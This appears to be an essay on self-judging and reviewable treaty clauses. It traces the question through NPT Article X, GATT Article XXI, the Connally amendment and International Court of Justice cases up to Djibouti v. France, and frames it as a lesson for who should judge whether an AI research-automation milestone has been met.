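# Self-judging and reviewable activation clauses in international law, and who should judge an AI milestone

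## Who decides whether a treaty condition is met

Many treaties contain activation clauses, under which a right or duty takes effect only once a stated condition holds. A state may suspend certain human rights in a public emergency, restrict trade in wartime, or leave an arms control treaty when extraordinary events endanger its interests. The parties may agree on the wording of a condition but disagree about whether it has been met. The state that wants to rely on the clause, a court, or an expert body may then decide. If governments agreed to take on duties at an AI research milestone, meaning an agreed level of automation of AI research and development, they would also have to choose who decides whether it had been reached.

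Under Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, a party may withdraw on three months' notice "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would use this right. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States questioned whether its reasons amounted to extraordinary events, the Security Council urged it to reconsider, and after intensive talks with the United States it stayed in for the time being (Schill and Briese 2009, *If the State Considers*). The restraints on North Korea were political. It had to state its reasons, and other governments could dispute them and take the matter to the Security Council.

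Article X is a self-judging clause, which leaves the state concerned to decide whether the condition holds. Schill and Briese define such a clause more fully as one that lets a state escape an obligation for reasons of its own, where the existence of grounds for escape depends mainly on that state's view. A reviewable clause is one whose condition a court, panel or other body may check for itself. Both kinds can appear in the same article. In a 1986 convention on criminal matters, France and Djibouti agreed that either could refuse legal assistance if it "considers" that helping would be likely to harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests, or if the offence was not punishable in both countries. A judge can check whether the offence was punishable by reading the two countries' criminal codes, but has to start from the refusing government's belief when reviewing a claim of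 harm to essential interests.

Lawyers use "self-judging" in two senses. Some reserve it for clauses that rule out all outside review. Schill and Briese apply it to any clause that gives weight to the state's own assessment, and treat how much review remains as a separate question. Their sense is more useful, because most of the litigation is about how much review remains.

### Four wordings

Schill and Briese argue that because states sign treaties to cooperate, nobody should presume a clause is self-judging. The text has to show it, usually through phrases like "if the state considers" or "in the state's opinion". Four wordings recur in security exceptions, the clauses that free a state from treaty duties for the sake of its essential security interests.

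| Wording | Example | Left to the state | Left to an outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| "necessary" | United States–Nicaragua friendship treaty, 1956 | Nothing with final effect | Whether the interest is essential and the measure necessary |
| "it considers necessary" | Australia–United States trade agreement, 2004 | Whether the measure is necessary and, on most readings, which interests are essential | Good faith |
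| "it considers necessary", plus a closed list of circumstances | GATT Article XXI(b), 1947 | The same | Good faith, and whether a listed circumstance exists |
| "it considers necessary", plus a statement that the tribunal must accept the invocation | United States–Peru trade agreement, 2006 | Virtually everything | Little beyond the fact that the state invoked the clause |

A closed list removes some of the freedom that "it considers" gives a state, so the state's freedom does not grow steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. Under the Australian wording a government can point to any security interest it regards as essential, while under the GATT wording its measure must also fall within one of a few named situations. The last wording gets its effect from a footnote in the Peru agreement, which says that if a party invokes the exception, the tribunal "shall find that the exception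 applies". India and Singapore reached a similar result in 2005 through an exchange of letters that made such decisions "non-justiciable". The United States has since argued that the GATT wording has the same effect without any footnote.

Countries do not always make wide use of a broad self-judging clause. The 1958 New York Convention obliges countries to enforce foreign arbitral awards, but a country may refuse if its own "competent authority" finds that enforcement would offend its public policy. Schill and Briese found that refusals were rare and that courts in most countries read "public policy" narrowly, although critics thought the exception could undermine the treaty. The comparison with security clauses is imperfect because the decision under the New York Convention generally falls to a national court, which has less to gain from a refusal than a government has from escaping a trade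 obligation it dislikes.

### Jurisdiction, scope and closeness of review

A government that calls a clause self-judging may be making any of three claims, which governments tend to conflate in litigation. Schill (2011), in *Self-Judging Clauses in International Dispute Settlement*, distinguishes them by asking whether such clauses remove a tribunal's jurisdiction or only change its standard of review.

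Jurisdiction is a tribunal's power to hear a case. If invoking the clause removes that power, the tribunal must stop before examining the facts. Justiciability is a related concept that concerns whether the tribunal can decide the subject of the dispute. Van den Bossche and Akpofure (2020), in *The Use and Abuse of the National Security Exception*, explain that a tribunal may have jurisdiction over a dispute that is not justiciable. They add that the difference often matters little in practice, because the complaining state gets no ruling either way. Schill and Briese conclude from case law and state practice that self-judging language leaves jurisdiction intact unless the treaty clearly provides otherwise.

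Drafters can assign each element of a clause separately to the state or to a tribunal, so a clause often can't be classified as simply self-judging or not. For example, a clause that allows action a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in time of war has at least three elements: whether there is a war, whether the interest is essential, and whether the action is necessary.

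The standard of review is how closely the reviewing body checks a state's decision. It ranges from checking only for good faith to deciding the facts afresh. Judges sometimes hold back even when the treaty does not ask them to, as the European Court of Human Rights regularly does when a government declares an emergency. Schill and Briese call this deference and distinguish it from discretion, which the treaty itself gives the state and which a tribunal exceeds its powers by overriding. Because judges can show less deference in the next case, a government that wants to be sure of having the decision needs a treaty that explicitly gives it that right.

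### Good faith and the potestative condition

The case for keeping some outside check begins with an old problem in contract law. A seller who promises to deliver "if I choose to" has promised nothing. Civil lawyers call this a potestative condition, meaning that the person the promise should bind can decide whether the condition is met. Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge of the International Court of Justice, applied the same objection to states in 1957. He wrote that a state that is bound only so far as it alone considers itself bound "has undertaken no obligation".

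Lauterpacht was writing about a declaration that one state had drafted by itself. Schill and Briese think self-judging clauses in treaties have a stronger claim to validity, because the other parties read the wording and consented to it. That is a good argument for validity, but it does not settle how much of the duty remains once a treaty contains such a clause.

Most lawyers look to good faith for the remaining limits on a self-judging clause. A seller who promises to deliver "unless I judge the road unsafe" keeps a good deal of freedom, but a buyer can still show that he lied about the road. For states, the duty of honesty is grounded in the text of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, which governs how other treaties work. Article 26 makes every treaty in force binding on its parties and requires them to perform it "in good faith". Article 31 requires them to interpret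 it in good faith too, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, their context, and the treaty's object and purpose. Neither duty was new in 1969, since the preamble describes good faith as a universally recognized principle. Applied to a self-judging clause, these duties lead to good-faith review, which checks that the state honestly holds the judgment it claims and is not using the clause to escape its obligations.

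The content of such a check is much less settled. Schill and Briese collect several versions from the scholarship on the GATT. Michael Hahn would ask whether the government genuinely believed that its security was at stake, and whether the measure in fact served to protect domestic industry. Wesley Cann would treat it as a sign of bad faith if two countries posed much the same threat and only one faced sanctions. Hannes Schloemann and Stefan Ohlhoff would require at least minimal proportionality between the threatened interest and the damage to the trading system. Dapo Akande and Sope Williams object that weighing proportionality takes back the decision that the treaty gave to the state. They would ask only whether the state genuinely saw serious and compelling reasons to act.

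The disagreement is about whether a tribunal may test only the sincerity of a government's belief or also its reasonableness. Insincerity is hard to prove because governments seldom put a bad motive in writing. A reasonableness test catches more abuse, but the stricter it is, the closer the tribunal comes to substituting its own view for the government's. Schill and Briese look for a solution in domestic administrative law, where courts control the discretion of government agencies mainly through procedural limits, without reassessing the policy itself.

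A duty to give reasons is a procedural limit that works without a judge. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, has an elaborate version. A state may withhold documents if it believes disclosure would harm its national security. It must then try to resolve the matter cooperatively with the Court and, if that fails, give specific reasons. If the Court concludes that the state is breaking its obligations, it can refer the matter to the assembly of member states or, in some cases, to the Security Council.

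### The International Court and the trade system

Two institutions have produced most of the rulings on these clauses. The International Court of Justice is the principal court of the United Nations and hears disputes between states. It can decide a case only if the states involved have consented, whether in a treaty, by special agreement for one dispute, or through a standing declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute. States may attach reservations to these declarations. If states disagree about whether their consent covers a case, the Court decides under Article 36(6).

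The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) sets rules for trade in goods. Its members came to refer disputes to panels of experts, who wrote a report on each complaint. Decisions required consensus, so a government could resist the creation of a panel or block the report. When Nicaragua complained in 1985 about an American trade embargo, the panel's mandate barred it from examining whether the United States had validly invoked the security exception.

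The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over the agreement in 1995 and reversed the rule. Its Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, now adopts a panel report unless every member agrees to reject it, which the winning side is unlikely to do. A report becomes legally binding only once adopted. Before then, the losing side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing group with seven seats. The United States has blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear a case. A losing government can now keep a report from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody can decide. Kho, McNamara and colleagues call this an appeal "into the void" in *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*. A dispute may therefore end without a final ruling even when the treaty makes the clause fully reviewable.

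### The structure of Article XXI

The GATT's security exception, Article XXI, is the model for most others in trade law. The later WTO agreements on services and on intellectual property repeat it with small changes. Van den Bossche and Akpofure count 291 regional and preferential trade agreements with a national security exception. The text of Article XXI, reprinted in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), has three paragraphs. Paragraph (a) lets a state withhold information whose disclosure "it considers contrary to its essential security interests". Paragraph (c) covers action a state takes to carry out its duties under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security, and has no self-judging words like "it considers".

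Nearly all the litigation over Article XXI concerns paragraph (b). Its chapeau, the opening words that govern the numbered items below them, protects a state's right to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also relate to fissionable materials, relate to traffic in arms or in other goods for supplying a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The chapeau of Article XX, which contains the GATT's general exceptions for purposes such as public health, forbids arbitrary discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. Article XXI has no such safeguard, so the duty of good faith matters more there.

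The answer then depends on which decisions the words "it considers" leave to the state. Kho and colleagues read them as covering both necessity and the state's choice of its own essential interests, because the text refers to "its" interests and each state may see those differently. Russia argued before a WTO panel that they also cover whether an emergency exists, so that no outsider may review the question. Ukraine, its opponent, answered that a list of situations would be pointless if the state had total discretion. Ukraine's argument fits the text better, and commentators before the case mostly agreed that the three listed items are objective conditions. They differed on how strictly to apply the third, "war or other emergency". Hahn thought its meaning was clear enough for a panel to check without deference, while Akande, Williams and others would have allowed the state some margin. In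 its 2019 report, the first to interpret Article XXI, the panel treated whether an emergency existed as a question for the panel to decide.

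## Reservations to the International Court's jurisdiction, 1946 to 1960

The United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in August 1946, with an exception for matters essentially within its domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States of America". The Senate added the quoted words at the urging of Tom Connally of Texas, and they became known as the Connally amendment. The amendment let the American government, instead of the Court, decide whether a dispute was domestic, even after another state had sued.

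Other governments copied the formula. France's 1949 declaration excluded matters that were essentially domestic "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* (1957) listed Mexico, Pakistan, India, South Africa and Liberia as having similar wording, and noted that Britain had just adopted a version limited to national security. India and South Africa had cancelled their earlier acceptances of the Court's jurisdiction in order to add the clause.

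### France's reservation in Norway's hands

France, as claimant, was the first government to lose a case because of the formula. Between 1885 and 1909 Norway and two state-backed banks had sold bonds in France and elsewhere. France maintained that the bonds promised payment in gold, which Norway disputed. The Bank of Norway stopped exchanging its notes for gold in 1914, resumed twice, and stopped again in 1931. A Norwegian law of 1923 let a debtor who had promised gold postpone payment if the creditor refused banknotes at their nominal gold value. France protested on behalf of its bondholders from 1925 and proposed various forms of arbitration. Norway replied each time that the bondholders should sue in Norwegian courts, which they never did. In July 1955 France took the dispute to the International Court.

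Norway's own declaration had no exception for domestic matters, but it accepted the Court's jurisdiction only on condition of reciprocity, that is, towards states that had accepted the same obligation. Norway mainly objected that the loans were a matter of Norwegian law. It added that, if any doubt remained, it could rely on the French reservation.

The Court decided the case on this second ground. According to the judgment in the International Court of Justice's *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957), jurisdiction came only from the two governments' separate declarations, so it existed only as far as the declarations overlapped. The French declaration was narrower, so it set the limit for both sides, and Norway could exclude whatever France could have excluded. Norway could use the French exception for disputes that Norway, not France, understood to be domestic. The Court found by twelve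 votes to three that it had no jurisdiction, and it did not rule on the question of gold.

France argued that Norway could not call the matter domestic because a 1907 convention on the recovery of contract debts, to which both countries belonged, made such debts a question of international law. The Court answered that the convention only obliged states to try arbitration before using force, so it did not prevent Norway from relying on the reservation. France also cited two treaties in which the countries had agreed to arbitrate or litigate certain disputes. The Court would not base jurisdiction on them because France had founded its application on the declarations alone.

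The majority did not examine whether the reservation was valid. Neither side had challenged it. France stood by its declaration and Norway was relying on it, so the Court treated the text as the common will of the parties. It applied the reservation "as it stands" and said that it was not prejudging the question of validity. Lauterpacht saw little significance in the parties' silence. France had written the clause and could hardly attack it, while Norway needed it as a defense. The same will usually be true when a defendant relies on a claimant's reservation, so a court that considers validity only when a party objects may rarely consider it.

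Some judges thought that the majority had given too much weight to a secondary argument. Basdevant, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant (translation)*, seriously doubted whether Norway's position should be read as a final determination that bound the Court. Read (1957), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Read*, would have rejected all of Norway's objections and decided the merits. Lauterpacht observed that Norway had hardly mentioned the reservation after first raising it, and he attributed this to a government's reluctance to rest its case on the bare assertion of its own will. The majority replied that Norway had never withdrawn the point and that a party must abandon an objection expressly, so Norway's reticence did not change the result.

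### Lauterpacht's argument that the acceptance was void

Lauterpacht agreed that the Court had no jurisdiction, but for a different reason. He called the French clause an "automatic reservation", because once a government invoked it the Court could only register the government's decision. He thought the clause was invalid and that it invalidated France's whole acceptance of jurisdiction.

He started from the objection to potestative conditions, that a state which alone decides whether it is bound has accepted no obligation. This premise was not enough by itself, because the reservation covered only domestic matters, and a promise that does not bind a state on those matters may still bind it on others.

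Lauterpacht argued that the exception for matters "essentially" within domestic jurisdiction could reach almost every dispute. He thought "essentially" was wider than "exclusively". Most international claims arise from a government's acts on its own territory or under its own laws, such as setting a tariff, restricting immigration or mistreating a foreigner. A government could plausibly call nearly any of these acts domestic. If it was also the sole judge of whether a matter was domestic, its legal obligation shrank to "a vanishing point".

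Lauterpacht also objected to the reservation under Article 36(6) of the Court's Statute, because it let one party settle a dispute about jurisdiction in the Court's place. He accepted that governments could narrow their consent as much as they liked, but held that the Court still had to decide whether a particular dispute fell within what was left. Defenders of the reservation said that the Court did decide, because the Court itself declined jurisdiction after a government invoked the clause. Lauterpacht dismissed this as a verbal point, because the government had made the actual decision.

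If the clause was invalid, the Court had to decide whether the rest of the declaration survived. It could strike out only the words "as understood by the Government of the French Republic", leaving an ordinary exception for domestic matters that the Court could apply itself. Lauterpacht accepted that a court may sever an invalid term if the term is not essential to the instrument, but he thought these words plainly were essential. The American Senate had insisted on the formula despite doubts about its legality, and two governments had withdrawn their acceptances to add it. The rapporteur of the foreign affairs committee had assured the French Chamber that the reservation safeguarded French rights in all circumstances. France would not have accepted the Court's jurisdiction without the words, and the Court could not hold it to an acceptance it had never given. Lauterpacht therefore concluded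 that the entire declaration had no legal effect and that France could not rely on it to sue.

The choice of reasoning mattered more to other countries than to France. The majority's reasoning left the United States and the other states with similar clauses with working declarations, while Lauterpacht's would have left them with none under which to sue. He regretted that these governments had not been heard, and pointed out that a judgment binds only the parties to the case.

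### Good faith, severance and applying the text

Norway's written objections offer one reply to Lauterpacht. Norway said that a government must interpret such a reservation in good faith. If a government invoked the clause in a case that was manifestly not domestic, it would be abusing its right, and the Court could still hear the case. On this view, the state has accepted a real but limited obligation.

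Lauterpacht had held much the same view in a 1953 report on the law of treaties for the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts, but he had abandoned it by 1957. He now argued that a duty of good faith has legal meaning only if someone impartial can find that a state has broken it. The governments that used the formula had repeatedly said that their own sense of duty and their reputation would restrain them, and had denied the Court any power to check. He also thought that a court could not tell a weak argument from a dishonest one without examining the merits of the dispute in depth, which it had no power to do.

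His answer depends heavily on governments' statements about the reservation, because the words "as understood by" do not mention good faith. A judge who gave those statements less weight could still check for good faith, as the Court did decades later with a self-judging treaty clause, and the claim that the state had accepted no obligation would then fail. The worry about the merits is harder to dismiss because it applies to any good-faith review, although a tribunal can limit the problem by intervening only when the government's claim is plainly untenable.

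The United States showed some restraint in an earlier case, which France had brought over the rights of American nationals in Morocco. Both countries' declarations contained the formula, but the United States let the case proceed without invoking it, saying that it kept the right to rely on its reservations in future. Lauterpacht regarded this as voluntary consent to one case, which did not show whether the declaration was binding.

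The argument for severance is stronger than he allowed. The governments that adopted the formula knew that its legality was in doubt, and a state that knowingly attaches a doubtful condition has little ground for complaint if the Court removes the condition and holds it to the commitment. But the Court takes jurisdiction only where a state clearly intended to confer it. In *Norwegian Loans*, severance would also have had the odd result that France gained from a flaw in its own text while Norway lost its defense.

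Applying the text as written, as the majority did, avoids that result and respects what each government agreed to. Lauterpacht thought the harm outweighed these benefits. He wrote that a court that enforces such declarations treats a statement of political purpose as law, and lets governments gain prestige from accepting the Court's jurisdiction while keeping their freedom to refuse it.

Only part of his argument applies to self-judging clauses in ordinary treaties. The objection under Article 36(6) concerns the Court's Statute. The other objection applies only to an exception wide enough to cancel the whole obligation, and a security exception in a trade agreement usually leaves most of the tariff commitments in force. Governments had seldom gone as far as the Connally formula in treaties on settling disputes. Lauterpacht examined more than two hundred such treaties from 1928 to 1948 and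 found perhaps six that let a party decide for itself whether a dispute was covered.

### The American position in *Interhandel*

The United States invoked its own reservation soon afterwards. During the Second World War it had seized shares in the General Aniline and Film Corporation, an American chemical company, as enemy property. Interhandel, a Swiss company, claimed the shares, and Switzerland brought the company's case to the Court in 1957. The United States declared that the sale or disposal of the shares was a domestic matter under the Connally amendment, and that its declaration settled the question.

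Lauterpacht recounts in *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* that the American agent called the objection "somewhat moot", because American law barred the government from disposing of the shares while Interhandel's suit was pending in American courts. The agent nevertheless asked the Court to rule on the objection. He also insisted that the American use of the reservation "is not arbitrary" (International Court of Justice, 1959). The Court dismissed the Swiss claim in March 1959 because Interhandel had not exhausted its remedies in the United States, and again left the validity of the reservation open.

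The United States was thus claiming a power that no tribunal could review while assuring the judges that it had used the power reasonably. These claims are compatible if reasonableness is only a matter of policy. They conflict if a government has a legal duty not to act arbitrarily, because the Court could then review whether it had met that duty. The United States soon had to choose between these positions, in a case where the other side invoked the reservation.

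### Bulgaria borrows the Connally amendment

On 27 July 1955 two Bulgarian fighters shot down an El Al airliner that had crossed into Bulgarian airspace, killing everyone on board, including nine Americans. Bulgaria at first admitted that its air defenses had acted with "a certain haste" and said it was prepared to pay compensation. In 1957 it denied responsibility and offered each family 56,000 leva, then about $8,300, as a gesture. The United States sued that October, claiming $257,875 in total. Bulgaria replied that it had determined the matter to be essentially within its domestic jurisdiction.

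The United States now argued for a limit on its own reservation. In its written reply, *Observations of U.S.A* (International Court of Justice, 1960), it conceded that Bulgaria could invoke the clause but denied that any state could use it to make an arbitrary determination in bad faith. It argued that shooting down a foreign airliner was evidently an international matter, and that the two governments had treated it as one throughout their negotiations. The limit it proposed was close to the position Norway had taken four years earlier, which Lauterpacht had rejected.

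Three months later the United States withdrew the argument. Eric Hager, the State Department's Legal Adviser, explained why in a letter of 13 May 1960, printed in the International Court of Justice's *Correspondence* on the case. The argument assumed that the Court could decide whether a determination was arbitrary, and the United States no longer accepted this. Hager returned to the position taken in *Interhandel*, that no tribunal could review a determination. He wrote that a determination barred jurisdiction absolutely, "irrespective of the propriety or arbitrariness" of what the government had decided. American policy was to avoid arbitrary determinations, but he said this did not change the clause's legal scope. He acknowledged that Bulgaria had the same power under the rule in *Norwegian Loans*. He asked the Court to discontinue the case, and Bulgaria did not object. The Court's *Case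 Concerning the Aerial Incident of 27 July 1955* (1960) ended with an order of 30 May, two days before the hearings were due to begin.

The reservation may not have been the only obstacle to a judgment for the United States. Bulgaria also argued that its 1921 acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction had lapsed, and the Court had accepted that argument in 1959 in Israel's case over the same aircraft. But to defeat Bulgaria's use of the reservation, the United States would have had to let the Court review American determinations in later cases, and it gave up the claim instead.

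### What reciprocity restrains

France and the United States had each written the formula to protect themselves as defendants, but it hurt them when they sued. The less often a government expects to sue, the less it gives up by reserving the decision for itself. In 1959 France replaced its declaration with one that left out the self-judging words, while the United States kept the Connally amendment.

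Reciprocity can also spread the use of self-judging reservations. Norway had accepted the Court's jurisdiction without one but ended up using its opponent's. Lauterpacht expected most declaring governments to do the same in time, because anyone sued by a state with an automatic reservation could borrow it. Reciprocity puts a state with such a reservation at a disadvantage when it wants to bring claims, but it does so by letting either side keep a dispute out of the Court.

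In a treaty, a self-judging clause is normally open to every party from the start, so no government needs to borrow it from another. A government that insists on deciding for itself whether a condition has been met must expect its rivals to do the same, including when it is trying to hold them to the treaty.

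## Security clauses before the International Court of Justice

The United States did not invoke the Connally amendment when Nicaragua sued it in 1984, and the amendment lapsed two years later with the whole American acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Nicaragua also based its case on a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries, so the Court had to interpret that treaty's security exception. In three disputes between 1986 and 2023, the Court applied American treaties that exempted "necessary" security measures, and it asked whether the government's measure was necessary. In a fourth dispute, between Djibouti and France, the exemption depended on what the state "considers". The Court still reviewed the government's decision, but it asked little more than whether the right official had given a reason of the permitted kind.

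### The American embargo on Nicaragua

Nicaragua complained that the United States had supported the contra rebels, mined its harbors and attacked its ports and oil installations. On 1 May 1985 President Reagan also imposed a general trade embargo, declaring Nicaragua's policies an extraordinary threat to American national security. Article XXI of the 1956 treaty exempted measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests.

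In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the security exception in the 1956 treaty between the United States and Nicaragua did not remove its jurisdiction over the dispute (para. 222). The Court compared the exception with GATT Article XXI, which covers action that a state "considers necessary". That wording already existed when the two governments concluded their treaty, but they did not use it.

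The Court then had to decide whether essential security interests faced a reasonable risk, and whether the measures were necessary and not merely useful (paragraph 224). It found that the mining and the attacks could not possibly have been necessary (paragraph 282). On the embargo, it found "no evidence at all" that Nicaragua's policies had become a threat to essential security interests by May 1985, since the United States had been criticizing the same policies for four years. The Court therefore rejected the exception and held that the embargo breached the treaty.

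The United States had withdrawn from the case in January 1985 and offered no defense on the merits, so the judgment is a poor guide to how the Court would treat a well-documented threat. But it shows that under a clause of this kind a president's declaration is not enough, and that a government that doesn't defend its claim will probably lose.

Nicaragua had meanwhile taken the embargo to the GATT. The United States objected to a panel in July 1985 and argued, according to GATT (1986), that Article XXI left each party to judge what its own security required. The panel could not rule on the exception because its mandate was restricted, although SUNS (1986), a trade news bulletin, reported that the panel did not refute Nicaragua's arguments. The difference in wording between the two treaties only partly explains why the Court and the panel treated the same embargo so differently.

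In paragraph 222, the Court used the comparison with the GATT clause only to confirm its power over the 1956 treaty. The paragraph can be read as conceding that the GATT clause is beyond review, but the Court did not need to decide that. The 2019 WTO panel considered that the Court's cases on these treaties did not govern Article XXI.

### Iran's oil platforms

The United States had signed a similar treaty with Iran in 1955. Article XX(1)(d) exempted measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests, again without "it considers". The dispute arose late in the Iran–Iraq war, as attacks on shipping spread through the Persian Gulf. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The United States blamed Iran and attacked two Iranian offshore oil complexes three days later. In April 1988 the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts*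 struck a mine near Bahrain, and four days later American forces attacked two more complexes. The United States claimed self-defense both times, while Iran said the attacks had violated the treaty's guarantee of freedom of commerce between the two countries (International Court of Justice, 2003).

The Court repeated that necessity was not purely a matter for the government's own judgment (paragraph 43). The United States asked for some discretion, but because it had used force, the Court interpreted "necessary" in light of the law on self-defense. The Court held that this law sets a strict and objective requirement that leaves no room for discretion (paragraph 73).

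The United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it, and could not. The Court found the evidence about the missile insufficient (paragraph 61). The evidence about the mine included serial numbers that matched Iranian mines, which the Court called highly suggestive but not conclusive (paragraph 71). The Court also noted that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about minelaying and attacks on shipping but never about military activity on the platforms, which did not suggest that it had thought attacking them necessary (paragraph 76). Comparing what a government says in court with how it behaved beforehand could also help expose an insincere claim under a self-judging clause.

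The International Court of Justice concluded that the attacks "cannot be justified as measures necessary" to protect American security (paragraph 125). But it also rejected Iran's claim, because neither attack had interfered with commerce that the treaty protected. The first two complexes had been under repair and were not producing oil, and by the time of the second attack an American embargo had stopped direct oil trade between the two countries. The ruling on the security exception therefore did not affect the outcome, and one judge who voted for the judgment refused to endorse that ruling.

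*Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans* distinguishes a test of reasonableness from a test of legality. Kooijmans would have accepted the government's assessment of the threat unless it was patently unreasonable, but strictly reviewed the legality of its response. His approach shows that a court can give a government some latitude even under a clause that says only "necessary". The majority gave none, but it was reviewing an armed attack, and most security measures in trade or finance do not involve force.

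### Frozen Iranian assets

The Court dealt with a financial measure under the same clause in *Certain Iranian Assets*. In 2012 the United States issued Executive Order 13599, which froze all property of the Iranian government and Iranian financial institutions within US jurisdiction. It defended the order as a response to Iran's support for terrorism, its missile program and deceptive banking practices. Iran sued in 2016.

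The United States first argued that the security exception placed the order outside the treaty, and so outside the Court's jurisdiction. The Court unanimously rejected this argument in February 2019, holding that the exception gave the parties a possible defense on the merits but did not restrict the Court's jurisdiction (paragraph 47).

In March 2023 the Court rejected the defense as well. It held that the United States had to show that the order was necessary and had not done so convincingly. Even if the United States had some margin of discretion, the Court could not simply accept its assertions. This test was milder than the one in *Oil Platforms*, but the state relying on the clause still had the burden of proof. The Court found that the United States had breached several treaty provisions, but it had no jurisdiction over the claims about Iran's central bank, which involved most of the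 money.

By then the United States had left both treaties. It gave notice of termination for the Nicaraguan treaty on the day it imposed the embargo, and for the Iranian treaty in October 2018, when the Court made an interim order against it in another case brought by Iran. A reviewable clause lets a court rule against a government, but it can't stop the government from withdrawing from the treaty afterwards.

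### Djibouti's request for the Borrel file

In October 1995 the charred body of Bernard Borrel, a French judge advising Djibouti's justice ministry, was found 80 kilometers from the capital. Djibouti investigated and concluded in 2003 that he had killed himself. French investigators came to suspect murder, and one witness implicated several Djiboutians, including Ismaël Omar Guelleh, who had since become president. Djibouti had carried out several French requests for evidence and even let French judges into presidential premises.

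In November 2004 a Djiboutian judge opened a new investigation and asked for the French file, which ran to 35 volumes. The judge made the request under the 1986 convention between Djibouti and France on criminal matters. Article 2(c) of that convention contains the self-judging exception for security and other essential interests.

The French government seemed willing at first. The defense minister did not object to handing over part of the file, leaving out certain intelligence material, and on 27 January 2005 the justice ministry told Djibouti's ambassador that it had asked for a copy to be sent by the end of February. But the decision belonged to the investigating judge, Sophie Clément, who refused on 8 February. She wrote in an internal note that the request looked like an abuse of process, meant to find out what was in a file that implicated Djibouti's own public prosecutor. She also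 wrote that sending the file would indirectly give French intelligence documents to a foreign political authority and endanger France's fundamental interests and the security of its agents.

Djibouti did not receive this explanation. On 6 June 2005, the French ambassador wrote only that France was "not in a position to comply". France later said that its justice ministry had sent a letter on 31 May citing Article 2(c), but it could not prove that the letter had been delivered, and the Court disregarded it. Djibouti first saw Clément's note in July 2007, when France filed its written defense.

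### Why the Court could hear the case

France had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. Djibouti filed its application anyway and invited France to consent. France did so in July 2006, but only for the claims in that application. Because of this limit, the Court declined, by thirteen votes to three, to rule on arrest warrants that French judges issued against two Djiboutian officials after Djibouti had filed its application.

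In *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008), France did not argue that the word "considers" in Article 2(c) put its refusal beyond review. The International Court of Justice recorded that France called jurisdiction over the dispute "beyond question" (paragraph 41). Djibouti described the article as a self-judging clause and accepted that it gave France wide discretion, but said France still had to act reasonably and in good faith. French counsel accepted that a state could misuse such a power.

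The judges therefore never had to answer a government that denied their power to review its decision. They cited the *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* judgments as the basis for that power (paragraph 145), but the treaties in those cases did not contain the words "it considers", and in *Nicaragua* the Court had relied on their absence. *Djibouti v. France* is good evidence that self-judging language does not automatically remove jurisdiction, but it is weaker authority against a government that argues that such language does remove it.

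### How the Court applied good faith

The Court agreed that Article 2 gave France "a very considerable discretion", but held that France had to exercise it in good faith. Neither country was a party to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, so the Court applied the convention's rules as customary law. It required a showing that France's reasons for refusing were among those Article 2 allowed, and that the official who refused had authority to do so under French law (paragraph 145).

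Djibouti argued that only the highest organs of a state could judge its essential interests, and that an investigating judge could not do so alone. But the Paris Court of Appeal had held in October 2006 that the government had to give its opinion and the investigating judge made the decision. That ruling came in a separate case that Borrel's widow had brought over political pressure on the judge. The International Court accepted it as a ruling on French law (paragraph 146). A minister who oversteps his powers can therefore fail the requirement of a competent decision-maker, but a state's own law and courts determine those powers.

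The Court relied on Clément's note to check the reasons for the refusal. She had cited intelligence documents, French interests and the safety of agents, all of which fell within Article 2(c). The Court noted that she had not explained why France could not send part of the file. French counsel told the Court that the sensitive information was spread throughout the file. The judges had not seen the file and did not test this claim, but they found Clément's reasons sufficient (paragraph 148). They later said France had invoked those reasons "in good faith", and refused to order the file's release with pages removed, partly because they did not know what was in it (paragraph 202).

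The Court thus accepted a written explanation, made at the time of the decision, that named interests of the right kind. It did not look for evidence that the harm was likely, or ask whether Clément's suspicion of Djibouti's motives, recorded in the same note, had influenced her. In the Iranian cases, by contrast, the United States had to substantiate the danger it claimed. The subject matter may explain some of the difference, since judges have good reason to be stricter about an armed attack than about a request for documents. But the Court itself tied its limited role in *Djibouti v. France* to the discretion that Article 2 gave.

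Keith (2008) voted for the judgment but argued in *Declaration of Judge Keith* that France had misused its power. In his view, good faith required a state to use a power for its proper purpose and ignore irrelevant factors, and the convention's purpose was to give the widest possible assistance. He noted that Clément appeared to have relied on the suspected abuse of process and a Djiboutian official's refusal to answer a summons, neither of which had anything to do with Article 2(c). He allowed that she might have mentioned them only as background.

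He criticized the scope of the refusal more strongly. The intelligence notes comprised 25 documents totalling about 50 pages, and France had already declassified them. Clément had read them but described the danger only in general terms. She did not explain why she had to withhold 35 volumes to protect 50 pages, or suggest that Djibouti narrow its request. French counsel told the Court that the notes permeated the file, but admitted that he had never seen them.

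Keith rejected the objection that a judge who asks these questions is second-guessing a national security decision. He said he was not weighing the harm to France, only asking whether Clément had considered the convention's purpose and the less drastic alternatives. His test would catch more abuse than the majority's, and it still leaves the state to decide what its security requires. But a well-advised government could satisfy it by adding a paragraph to its file about the alternatives it had rejected.

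### The duty to give reasons

France did lose on one point, Article 17 of the convention, which provided that "[r]easons shall be given" for any refusal and had no self-judging words. France argued that citing Article 2(c) was reason enough, that Djibouti already knew which clause was involved, and that Djibouti had in any case learned the full reasons during the proceedings.

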